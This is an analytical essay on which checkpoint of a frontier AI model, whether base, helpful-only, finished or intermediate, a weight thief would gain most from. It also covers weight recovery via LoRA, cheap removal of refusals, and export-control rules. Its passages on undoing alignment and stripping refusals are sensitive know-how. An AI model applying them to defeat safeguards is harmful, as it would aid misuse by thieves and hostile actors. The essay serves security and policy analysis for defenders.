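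The amount of new training matters too. Cursor did so much that Moonshot's choices about tone and tool use probably had little influence on the final model. If a thief could afford only a short training run, the model would keep more of the traits its original developer gave it, good and bad.

### What a finished model lacks as a starting point

A finished model's answers tend to be less varied than a base model's. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* notes that some researchers value base models for their more varied and less constrained output. Variety matters for further RL because nearly identical attempts tend to all succeed or all fail, which teaches the model nothing. Composer 2's rising best-of-several scores suggest that K2.5 still had enough variety for programming, at least after Cursor's continued pretraining.

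Post-training also leaves habits that suit one developer's purposes. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that some models trained for code reasoning put their answers to ordinary questions inside Python programs. Others gave a number when the question asked for a multiple-choice letter. Someone who builds on such a model first has to train these habits away. K2.5's lower scores in Cursor's software may be partly due to such habits, because Moonshot had trained it with different tools and instructions.

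Harmon and colleagues also measured how much models forget in later training. They compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints from which their developers had trained them, using questions from almost 100 subject areas. An average score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers make up for lost ones. The researchers therefore counted the questions that each model had answered correctly before the training and got wrong afterwards, and subtracted the number that lucky guesses would explain. For questions with $k$ options, their measure is

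$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right),$$

where $F$ is the share of questions that changed from right to wrong, and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. Suppose a model improves from 70% to 80% on four-option questions, losing 5% of the answers and gaining 15%. Guessing would explain two percentage points of each, which leaves 3% forgotten and 13% gained.

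The table gives their main findings. Forgetting counts as low if it is under 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%.

| Starting point | Further training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Continued pretraining in one field | Low to moderate | Small outside the field |
| Base | Reasoning examples or RL | Mostly low, higher for culture | Moderate to large in mathematics and logic |
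| Instruction-following model | A small set of reasoning examples | Low | Small, except in mathematics |
| Instruction-following model | A large reasoning dataset or RL | Varies widely | Varies widely |

The base models gained more, but this doesn't show that they ended up better. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, which a finished model can already do. The models in the last row also came from different teams with different data. Those trained on a broad mixture mostly kept their other abilities, while those trained narrowly on code lost many of them. To isolate the effect of the starting point, somebody would have to give the same training to a base model and to the finished model made from it.

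The table doesn't cover Cursor's route, which was to continue pretraining a finished model. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Lee, which found that continued pretraining damaged a model's abilities and alignment and changed the way it answered. Cursor followed it with SFT and a great deal of RL, which could rebuild the skills it needed, and a company making a programming model can accept losses in other abilities. A thief who wanted a general assistant would have to repair more of the damage.

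Some of the loss may also be recoverable. When a model gives a wrong answer after training, the fact may still be in its weights even though a particular prompt no longer elicits it. The best use of a finished model might then be to retrain its behaviour without reteaching it everything.

Having both checkpoints doesn't make it easy to combine their advantages. Harmon and colleagues tried averaging the weights of three trained models with those of the checkpoints they were trained from. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made two of the models worse. The third improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

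### Attempts to get the base model back

A thief who could turn a finished model back into its base would have little reason to look for the base itself. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that this is possible in one special case, which depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This fine-tuning method saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them. The developer can then merge the two into a file of the usual form.

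For one table of weights in the network, the result is

$$W'_i=W+M_i,$$

where $W$ is the original table, $M_i$ is the correction and $W'_i$ is what the published file contains. With only one file, many different pairs of $W$ and $M_i$ would give the same sum. But if several models share the same original and differ only in their corrections, an algorithm can look for the one table that leaves a simple correction in every case.

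This is possible because the corrections are simple. A table with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA correction of rank 16, a typical small size, has only about 131,000 independent ones. Each additional model therefore adds far more known numbers than unknown ones.

Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion and a language model from Mistral with about 7 billion weights. They recovered the original weights almost exactly. In their published examples, the restored Mistral model continues a text in the same words as the original. The calculation takes less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards.

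A thief is unlikely to recover the base of a stolen frontier model this way. The thief would need several versions made from the same base, each differing from it only by a small correction, and Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major family of models whose developer had aligned several versions like that. Full post-training can change every weight, as Cursor's RL did to K2.5, so the total change may not be simple enough to separate from the base.

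OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight reasoning models, without its base model. In 2025 the researcher Jack Morris fine-tuned the finished model to continue ordinary text again, rather than trying to calculate the base model's weights. He wrote that he had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training".

The change was very small. According to the model's description on Hugging Face, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he applied a rank-16 LoRA correction to just three of the network's layers. The correction had about 60 million trainable numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. The result can generate arbitrary text as a base model does, although the description warns that it is a research prototype.

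How close Morris came to recovering the base model depends on what someone wants to use it for. His model shows that post-training hadn't destroyed gpt-oss-20b's ability to continue ordinary text, and that a little fine-tuning could bring this behaviour back. But it still contains nearly all of OpenAI's post-trained weights. Without the original base, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model's probabilities are close to the original ones, or whether answers that post-training had made rare are common again. If those answers are still rare, RL on Morris's model could miss solutions that RL on the original base would find.

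## What each checkpoint is worth to different thieves

Cursor started from a finished model and DeepSeek returned several times to its base, both for good reasons. A thief's choice also depends on how soon the thief needs to use the model and what the thief could have downloaded for free.

### A simple account of worth

The worth of a stolen file to a particular thief can be written as

$$W = V - C - L - A.$$

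$V$ is the value, over some fixed period, of what the thief could do with the model if it were ready on the day of the theft. $C$ is the cost of finishing it, including chips, staff, example answers, RL environments and the work of getting the file to run. $L$ is the value lost while the thief finishes it. The thief can use a free model in the meantime, so $L$ counts only the extra value the finished model would have provided. $A$ is the value the best free open-weight model would have provided over the whole period. If $W$ is negative, the file is worth nothing, because the thief would do better with the free model.

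The formula leaves out the cost of the theft itself and the risk of getting caught. Both could differ between checkpoints if the developer guards them differently.

$A$ is the easiest term to estimate, because anyone can download the free models and test them. They are already good enough for many purposes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and can be freely customised. $C$ is partly known. Repeating Olmo 3's post-training would cost less than $700,000 in chip time, but no closed laboratory has published a comparable figure for a frontier model, and the environments could cost more than the chips. $L$ depends on how long finishing the model takes and how fast the free models catch up. Only the thief can know $V$, and a thief who takes a base model has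 to guess it, because nobody can be sure how good the model will be after training.

### A worked example

The dollar figures here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the frontier by about four months, so the example covers four months. Suppose a finished frontier model is worth $100 million a month to whoever steals it. The best free model is worth $50 million a month on the day of the theft and improves steadily until it matches the stolen one at the end of the fourth month. Over those four months, the free model would have given the thief $300 million.

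One thief, a laboratory with a training cluster and an RL team, can post-train the base model for its own purposes in one month for $20 million, and the result is worth $125 million a month to it. It could instead give the stolen post-trained model the same extra training. Behaviors left over from the developer's post-training would limit the value of that version to $115 million a month, but the laboratory could use the stolen model as it is during the month of training.

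The other thief is a small group with no computing cluster and no staff to train models. It would need three months and $60 million to post-train the base model, and would end up with a model worth only $80 million a month. Getting any file to run costs either thief $2 million. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Thief and file | $V$ | $C$ | $L$ | $A$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
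| Laboratory, finished file used as it is | 400 | 2 | 0 | 300 | 98 |
| Laboratory, base | 500 | 22 | 69 | 300 | 109 |
| Laboratory, finished file trained further | 460 | 22 | 15 | 300 | 123 |
| Small group, finished file used as it is | 400 | 2 | 0 | 300 | 98 |
| Small group, base | 320 | 62 | 34 | 300 | −76 |

The base would not be worth taking for the small group even if the training cost nothing. The group would finish training after three months, and by then the free model would be worth $87.5 million a month, more than the group's own model.

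For the laboratory, the base model is worth slightly more than the finished model used as is. If post-training takes two months instead of one, though, the base model's value falls to $53 million and the finished model is worth more. The laboratory's own version would then have to be worth about $148 million a month to justify the wait, nearly 50% more than the developer's.

The laboratory gains most by taking the finished file and training it further, because it has a frontier model to use from the first day. The base is worth more to it only if it is a much better starting point. In this example, the version made from the base has to be worth about $15 million a month more than the one made from the finished file. The ranking for a capable thief depends on this difference, which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

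The cost of post-training matters little here. Doubling the $20 million would lower the value of both of the laboratory's training options equally. Using the finished file as it is would then become the second-best choice, but the order of the two training options would not change.

### How fast the advantage disappears

If the gap between a stolen model and the best free one closes in a straight line over $\ell$ months, a thief who starts using the model after $t$ months gets only a fraction

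$$\left(1-\frac{t}{\ell}\right)^2$$

of the total advantage. The fraction is squared because a late start costs the thief twice, leaving less time to use the model and a smaller lead during that time.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and describes it as steady for several years. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares China's best models, most of which are open, with American ones across dozens of tests and finds a gap of six and a half months.

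| Months before first use | Advantage left, four-month gap | Advantage left, 6.5-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 72% |
| 2 | 25% | 48% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% |

Both files lose value at this rate after the theft, but the base model loses some of its value before anyone can use it. Progress is also less smooth than in the formula. A single release such as Kimi K3 can erase most of a lead overnight, and an average over many tests can hide a skill in which free models are much further behind.

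The cost of training an equally good model falls more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, an equivalent training run would still cost about 71% as much after four months, by which time a free model might have erased the stolen one's lead. A developer who values a stolen file at its training cost will therefore overstate its worth to a thief, sometimes by a lot.

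The date of the theft can matter as much as the choice of file, because the base model exists before the finished one. If a developer spends three months on post-training and testing, a thief who copies the base model the day pretraining ends and works equally fast will have a finished model on the developer's release date. A thief who copies the base model on the release date starts three months behind.

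### Unreleased models that speed up research

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists reasons an attacker might want frontier weights and finds several of them weak. He argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind, stolen weights add little to what an attacker can already get for free. He also argues that a thief who sold access to the stolen model would struggle to match the developer's prices without its scale and chips, and would learn little about how to build the next model. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but the account above makes the same comparison with free models and supports his first argument for a model already on sale. However, the published estimates put the gap at two or three times his "couple months", so the weights are worth somewhat more to a thief than he suggests.

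He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a model that makes research five times as fast. Banerjee thinks such a model would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

Some arithmetic suggests that the gain would be large, but that it might not amount to leapfrogging. Suppose the developer is six months ahead, measured in months of research at the normal pace. It uses its new model to do five months' worth of research every month, while a rival carries on at the normal pace. After half a year the developer is

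$$6+(5-1)\times6=30$$

months ahead. If the rival steals the model and gets the same speed-up, the developer is still only six months ahead. The theft has saved the rival two years' worth of research without closing the original gap. To overtake, the rival would need something more, such as more chips for experiments. The assumption of an equal speed-up is also generous to a Chinese thief, because the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and research agents need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

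The exception may soon apply to real models. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the sentence isn't a forecast. But Anthropic knows its own research best, and Zvi finds the warning alarming.

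A model that does research has to plan experiments, write code and work with tools for hours or days. It gets much of that ability from RL on long agent tasks, the part of post-training that outsiders find hardest to copy. The better target in this exception is therefore the finished model, or whichever late checkpoint the developer's own staff are using. A stolen base from the same family would not speed up research until the thief had repeated that training, and each month of delay would put the thief much further behind than in the example above, because the developer would be pulling ahead five times as fast.

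Banerjee also points out that laboratories would probably tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only one chance. The attacker therefore has a reason to wait for an unreleased model worth the risk, and to take a file whose value doesn't depend on further training going well.

### Who would take which file

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that his team at RAND sorts attackers into five classes. The lowest class is amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days to spend, and the next is professional hackers with up to $10,000. Large criminal organisations can put up to $1 million and dozens of people into an attack. Capable states can put $10 million and hundreds of people into a routine operation. A handful of states could spend $1 billion and use thousands of people on a top priority. The team puts insiders in the same class as criminal organisations, mainly because many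 of the same defences work against both.

These budgets are for the attack itself, but they also roughly indicate what an attacker could do afterwards. A state that can spend $1 billion on a theft can afford to post-train a base model, though it may not have an RL team to do the work.

**A state-backed AI laboratory** has the strongest reason of any thief to take the base model. It has plans for its own products and staff who can do the post-training, and a large base model would spare it a pretraining run it may not have the chips for. But the post-trained model offers most of the same advantages. The laboratory could train it further, and meanwhile use it to write code, grade answers and train the laboratory's own models token by token. The base model would be the better choice if the laboratory planned a large new stage of pretraining, like the one Moonshot ran to make K2.5 from a checkpoint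 near the end of K2's pretraining.

Khanna's warning that China could wipe out the American lead with one click concerns this kind of thief, and it is roughly right about a finished model on the day of the theft. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind, stealing the best American one would close that gap at once. The gap would not stay closed by itself, because the American companies would still have their researchers, their methods and far more chips, and would release better models within months. A stolen base model would not close the gap even at first, because the Chinese laboratory would still have to train it for weeks or months.

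**An intelligence service that wants immediate use** would prefer the finished model. It may have a few important questions, or a backlog of documents to search and translate, and it wants to hide its interests from an American company that monitors its customers. Running a free model on its own machines already gives it that privacy, so it would gain only the difference in quality from theft. The service could sample a base model many times, but intelligence work seldom has an automatic way to pick out the right answer. A service that wanted to understand how a rival government's AI systems behave would also need the finished model, because the base model behaves differently.

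Either file would be more useful to an agency that can pass it to a laboratory than to one without technical staff. A state could use a single stolen file for both purposes, but only the post-trained model suits both from the start.

**A commercial rival** has the most to lose from getting caught. It can't sell a stolen model under its own name without risking a lawsuit or prosecution, and the developer might recognise the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase in a distinctive way, then try the phrase on a suspicious product. If the developer adds this mark only in post-training, the base model won't have it, so a developer that wants to identify every stolen checkpoint has to add the mark earlier.

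The rival also has legal or less risky ways to get much of what it wants. It can build on a free model, as Cursor did, or train its own model on a finished model's answers. These alternatives reduce the value of a stolen finished model more than that of a stolen base, because training on answers mainly copies the effects of post-training. The base could therefore be the more valuable file for a rival with a strong post-training team, a customer account and too few chips for a large pretraining run. This seems to be the only type of thief for which the base has a practical advantage, and only if the free bases are clearly worse than the stolen one.

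**A criminal group** needs a model that already works, so it would want a base model only to sell it. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, although he doubts they are worth that much, for the reasons given above. Which file was worth more would then depend on the buyer, and a buyer with a laboratory might want either.

Even a finished frontier model is hard for criminals to run, because they would have to pay for many suitable machines. Many instead take over models that other people are paying to run, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes. Free open-weight models are also getting better at hacking, the skill that interests criminals most. Zvi notes that one of them, GLM 5.3, was able to compromise the Firefox browser.

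Unlike ordinary criminals, a group that wanted to cause mass harm might need the model only once. Nevo's argument applies to such a group, which wouldn't care that the developer had a better model a few months later. Khanna also warned of theft by a hostile non-state actor. Neither man distinguished between checkpoints, but a finished model would be far more useful than a base model in both scenarios, since a small violent group is unlikely to have an RL team.

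Nevo's argument has a limit that was less visible in 2024. A stolen model stays just as dangerous when a newer closed model appears, but a free model with the same dangerous skill makes the theft unnecessary, so the stolen file adds danger only until free models gain that skill. If free models trail closed ones in that skill by four to six and a half months, as they do on average, this period is short. It could be much longer if developers of open models deliberately left certain knowledge out of their training data. Nevo also claims that theft might give a country years of advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of months unless the stolen model speeds up research, as in Banerjee's exception.

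### Refusals and the helpful-only checkpoint

A base model has had no training to refuse, while a thief who takes a finished model may need to remove its refusals. Nevo and Banerjee both expect anyone who holds the weights to be able to do this, and Jack Morris's small correction to gpt-oss-20b in 2025 showed how little further training it can take to undo some effects of post-training. Removing refusals adds a small amount to $C$ for the finished model, much less than post-training a base from scratch would add for the base.

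A base model that doesn't refuse a dangerous question may still continue it with more questions instead of answering. To get reliable help, the thief has to either train the model to follow instructions or write every prompt to work around the lack of that training.

Leaving a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data protects every checkpoint, from the base to the finished model. Careful data selection is therefore a more dependable safeguard against theft than refusals, though the model may also lose some legitimate knowledge.

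A helpful-only checkpoint is a third target, and probably the best of the three for misuse. It follows instructions and uses tools as the finished model does, but the thief doesn't have to remove any refusals. That saves only a little money if refusals are cheap to remove, but it also avoids the risk that removing them could damage other abilities or leave gaps the thief doesn't notice. The developer has already tested its helpful-only model on dangerous subjects, because measuring what a model could do without refusals is one of the main reasons for making one. If the model did well, the test results would be worth stealing too.

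For a thief with no interest in the subjects a finished model refuses, a helpful-only model differs little in value from the finished one. A foreign laboratory that wants a programming model gains almost nothing from the lack of refusals, and it might lose some of the polish that the last stages of post-training add. The value of a helpful-only model therefore depends on how much of the rest of post-training it has been through. One made from a late checkpoint is close to a finished model, while one made from an early checkpoint is somewhere between a base model and a finished one.

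Laboratories now keep more versions than this list suggests. Anthropic, for example, has released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If two such products are separate files, stealing the less restricted one would save a thief some work. If they are one file behind different filters, stealing that file would give the thief the model behind both products. Customers may not be able to tell which arrangement a laboratory uses. Even the less restricted product may not be strictly helpful-only, because it can still have had some refusal training.

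Avoiding refusals is therefore a weak reason to steal the base model rather than one of the other two checkpoints. A thief without trainers who wants a model that doesn't refuse should prefer the helpful-only model, and a thief with trainers can deal with the finished model's refusals while training it further.

### Which checkpoints the rules protect

Politicians have asked about theft in general terms. In April 2026, senators asked nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, how they manage insider risk, whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they would tell the government about threats they detect (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Khanna asked about attempts to reach model weights in letters that Alper reported in October. He wrote that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity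 of a handful of companies. These questions are sensible, but a company could answer them with only its commercial models in mind.

The same ambiguity can affect the companies' own promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that ties the protection of a model's weights to its capabilities. This is reasonable and should cover a helpful-only model, which does at least as well as the finished one on dangerous tasks. It works less well for a base model. V3-Base solved about 16% of the AIME problems before RL and 78% afterwards, so testing it directly would have badly underestimated its potential. Such a framework protects a base model properly only if the company rates it by the best model a thief could make from it.

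Intermediate checkpoints raise a similar problem. Engineers regularly save the weights during a long RL run, and a copy from near the end is almost as useful as the final one. If security requirements begin when the company evaluates a finished model, that copy may already have spent weeks on a training cluster. To make clear what it covers, a framework would have to name base, helpful-only and intermediate checkpoints and state the level of protection for each. A general promise to secure "model weights" could cover all of them, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the company applies the same controls to a research file as to its main product.

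Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer could protect its weights more strongly than its methods if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. By the same reasoning, a company could protect a base model less strongly than a post-trained one if it thought thieves were less likely to target the base. That would be risky, though, because researchers start many experiments from the base, so many staff may have a reason to access it. And a thief who already has good post-training methods, or can steal those too, gets much more out of the base than you would expect from its test scores.

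The American government came closer to a precise rule in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total included fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining, but not the collection and curation of training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

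This approach made no distinction between a base and a finished model as long as both were over the threshold. A helpful-only version over the threshold counted too, whether or not it refused anything. Near the threshold, however, a base could escape while the finished model did not. Suppose post-training uses a share $s$ of the computing that went into the base. The finished model reaches $10^{26}$ operations, but the base stays below it, if the base took between

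$$\frac{10^{26}}{1+s}\quad\text{and}\quad10^{26}$$

operations. When post-training was 10% of pretraining, the range was narrow, from about $0.91\times10^{26}$ upwards. If the two stages use equal amounts, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, any base between $0.5\times10^{26}$ and $10^{26}$ operations escapes. The rule treated an operation in RL the same as one in pretraining, even though RL operations cost more and may change the model's usefulness more.

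The threshold would also have missed some very capable models. If Cursor's stated share is right, Composer 2.5 took about $4\times10^{25}$ operations in all, including Moonshot's. That would have put it well under the threshold, even though it matched models from much larger companies on Cursor's kind of programming.

The rule anticipated attempts to treat a modified model as a new one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that further training, including fine-tuning, would not change the status of a controlled model produced abroad, and neither would quantization, which stores the weights in a smaller number format. A company therefore couldn't have turned a controlled base model into an uncontrolled product by post-training it. Although export controls bind companies rather than thieves, the rule was also relevant to theft because it set security conditions for storing advanced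 models in countries with a higher risk of diversion.

The rule never took full effect. Steptoe reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that the Commerce Department would not enforce it in the meantime. On 12 June 2026, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), the department used its export powers to require a licence for the public distribution of a single frontier model, apparently by sending the company a letter. Such a requirement applies to the version a company wants to release, so it presumably puts no new duty on the company to guard the base and helpful-only checkpoints that it never intended to distribute.
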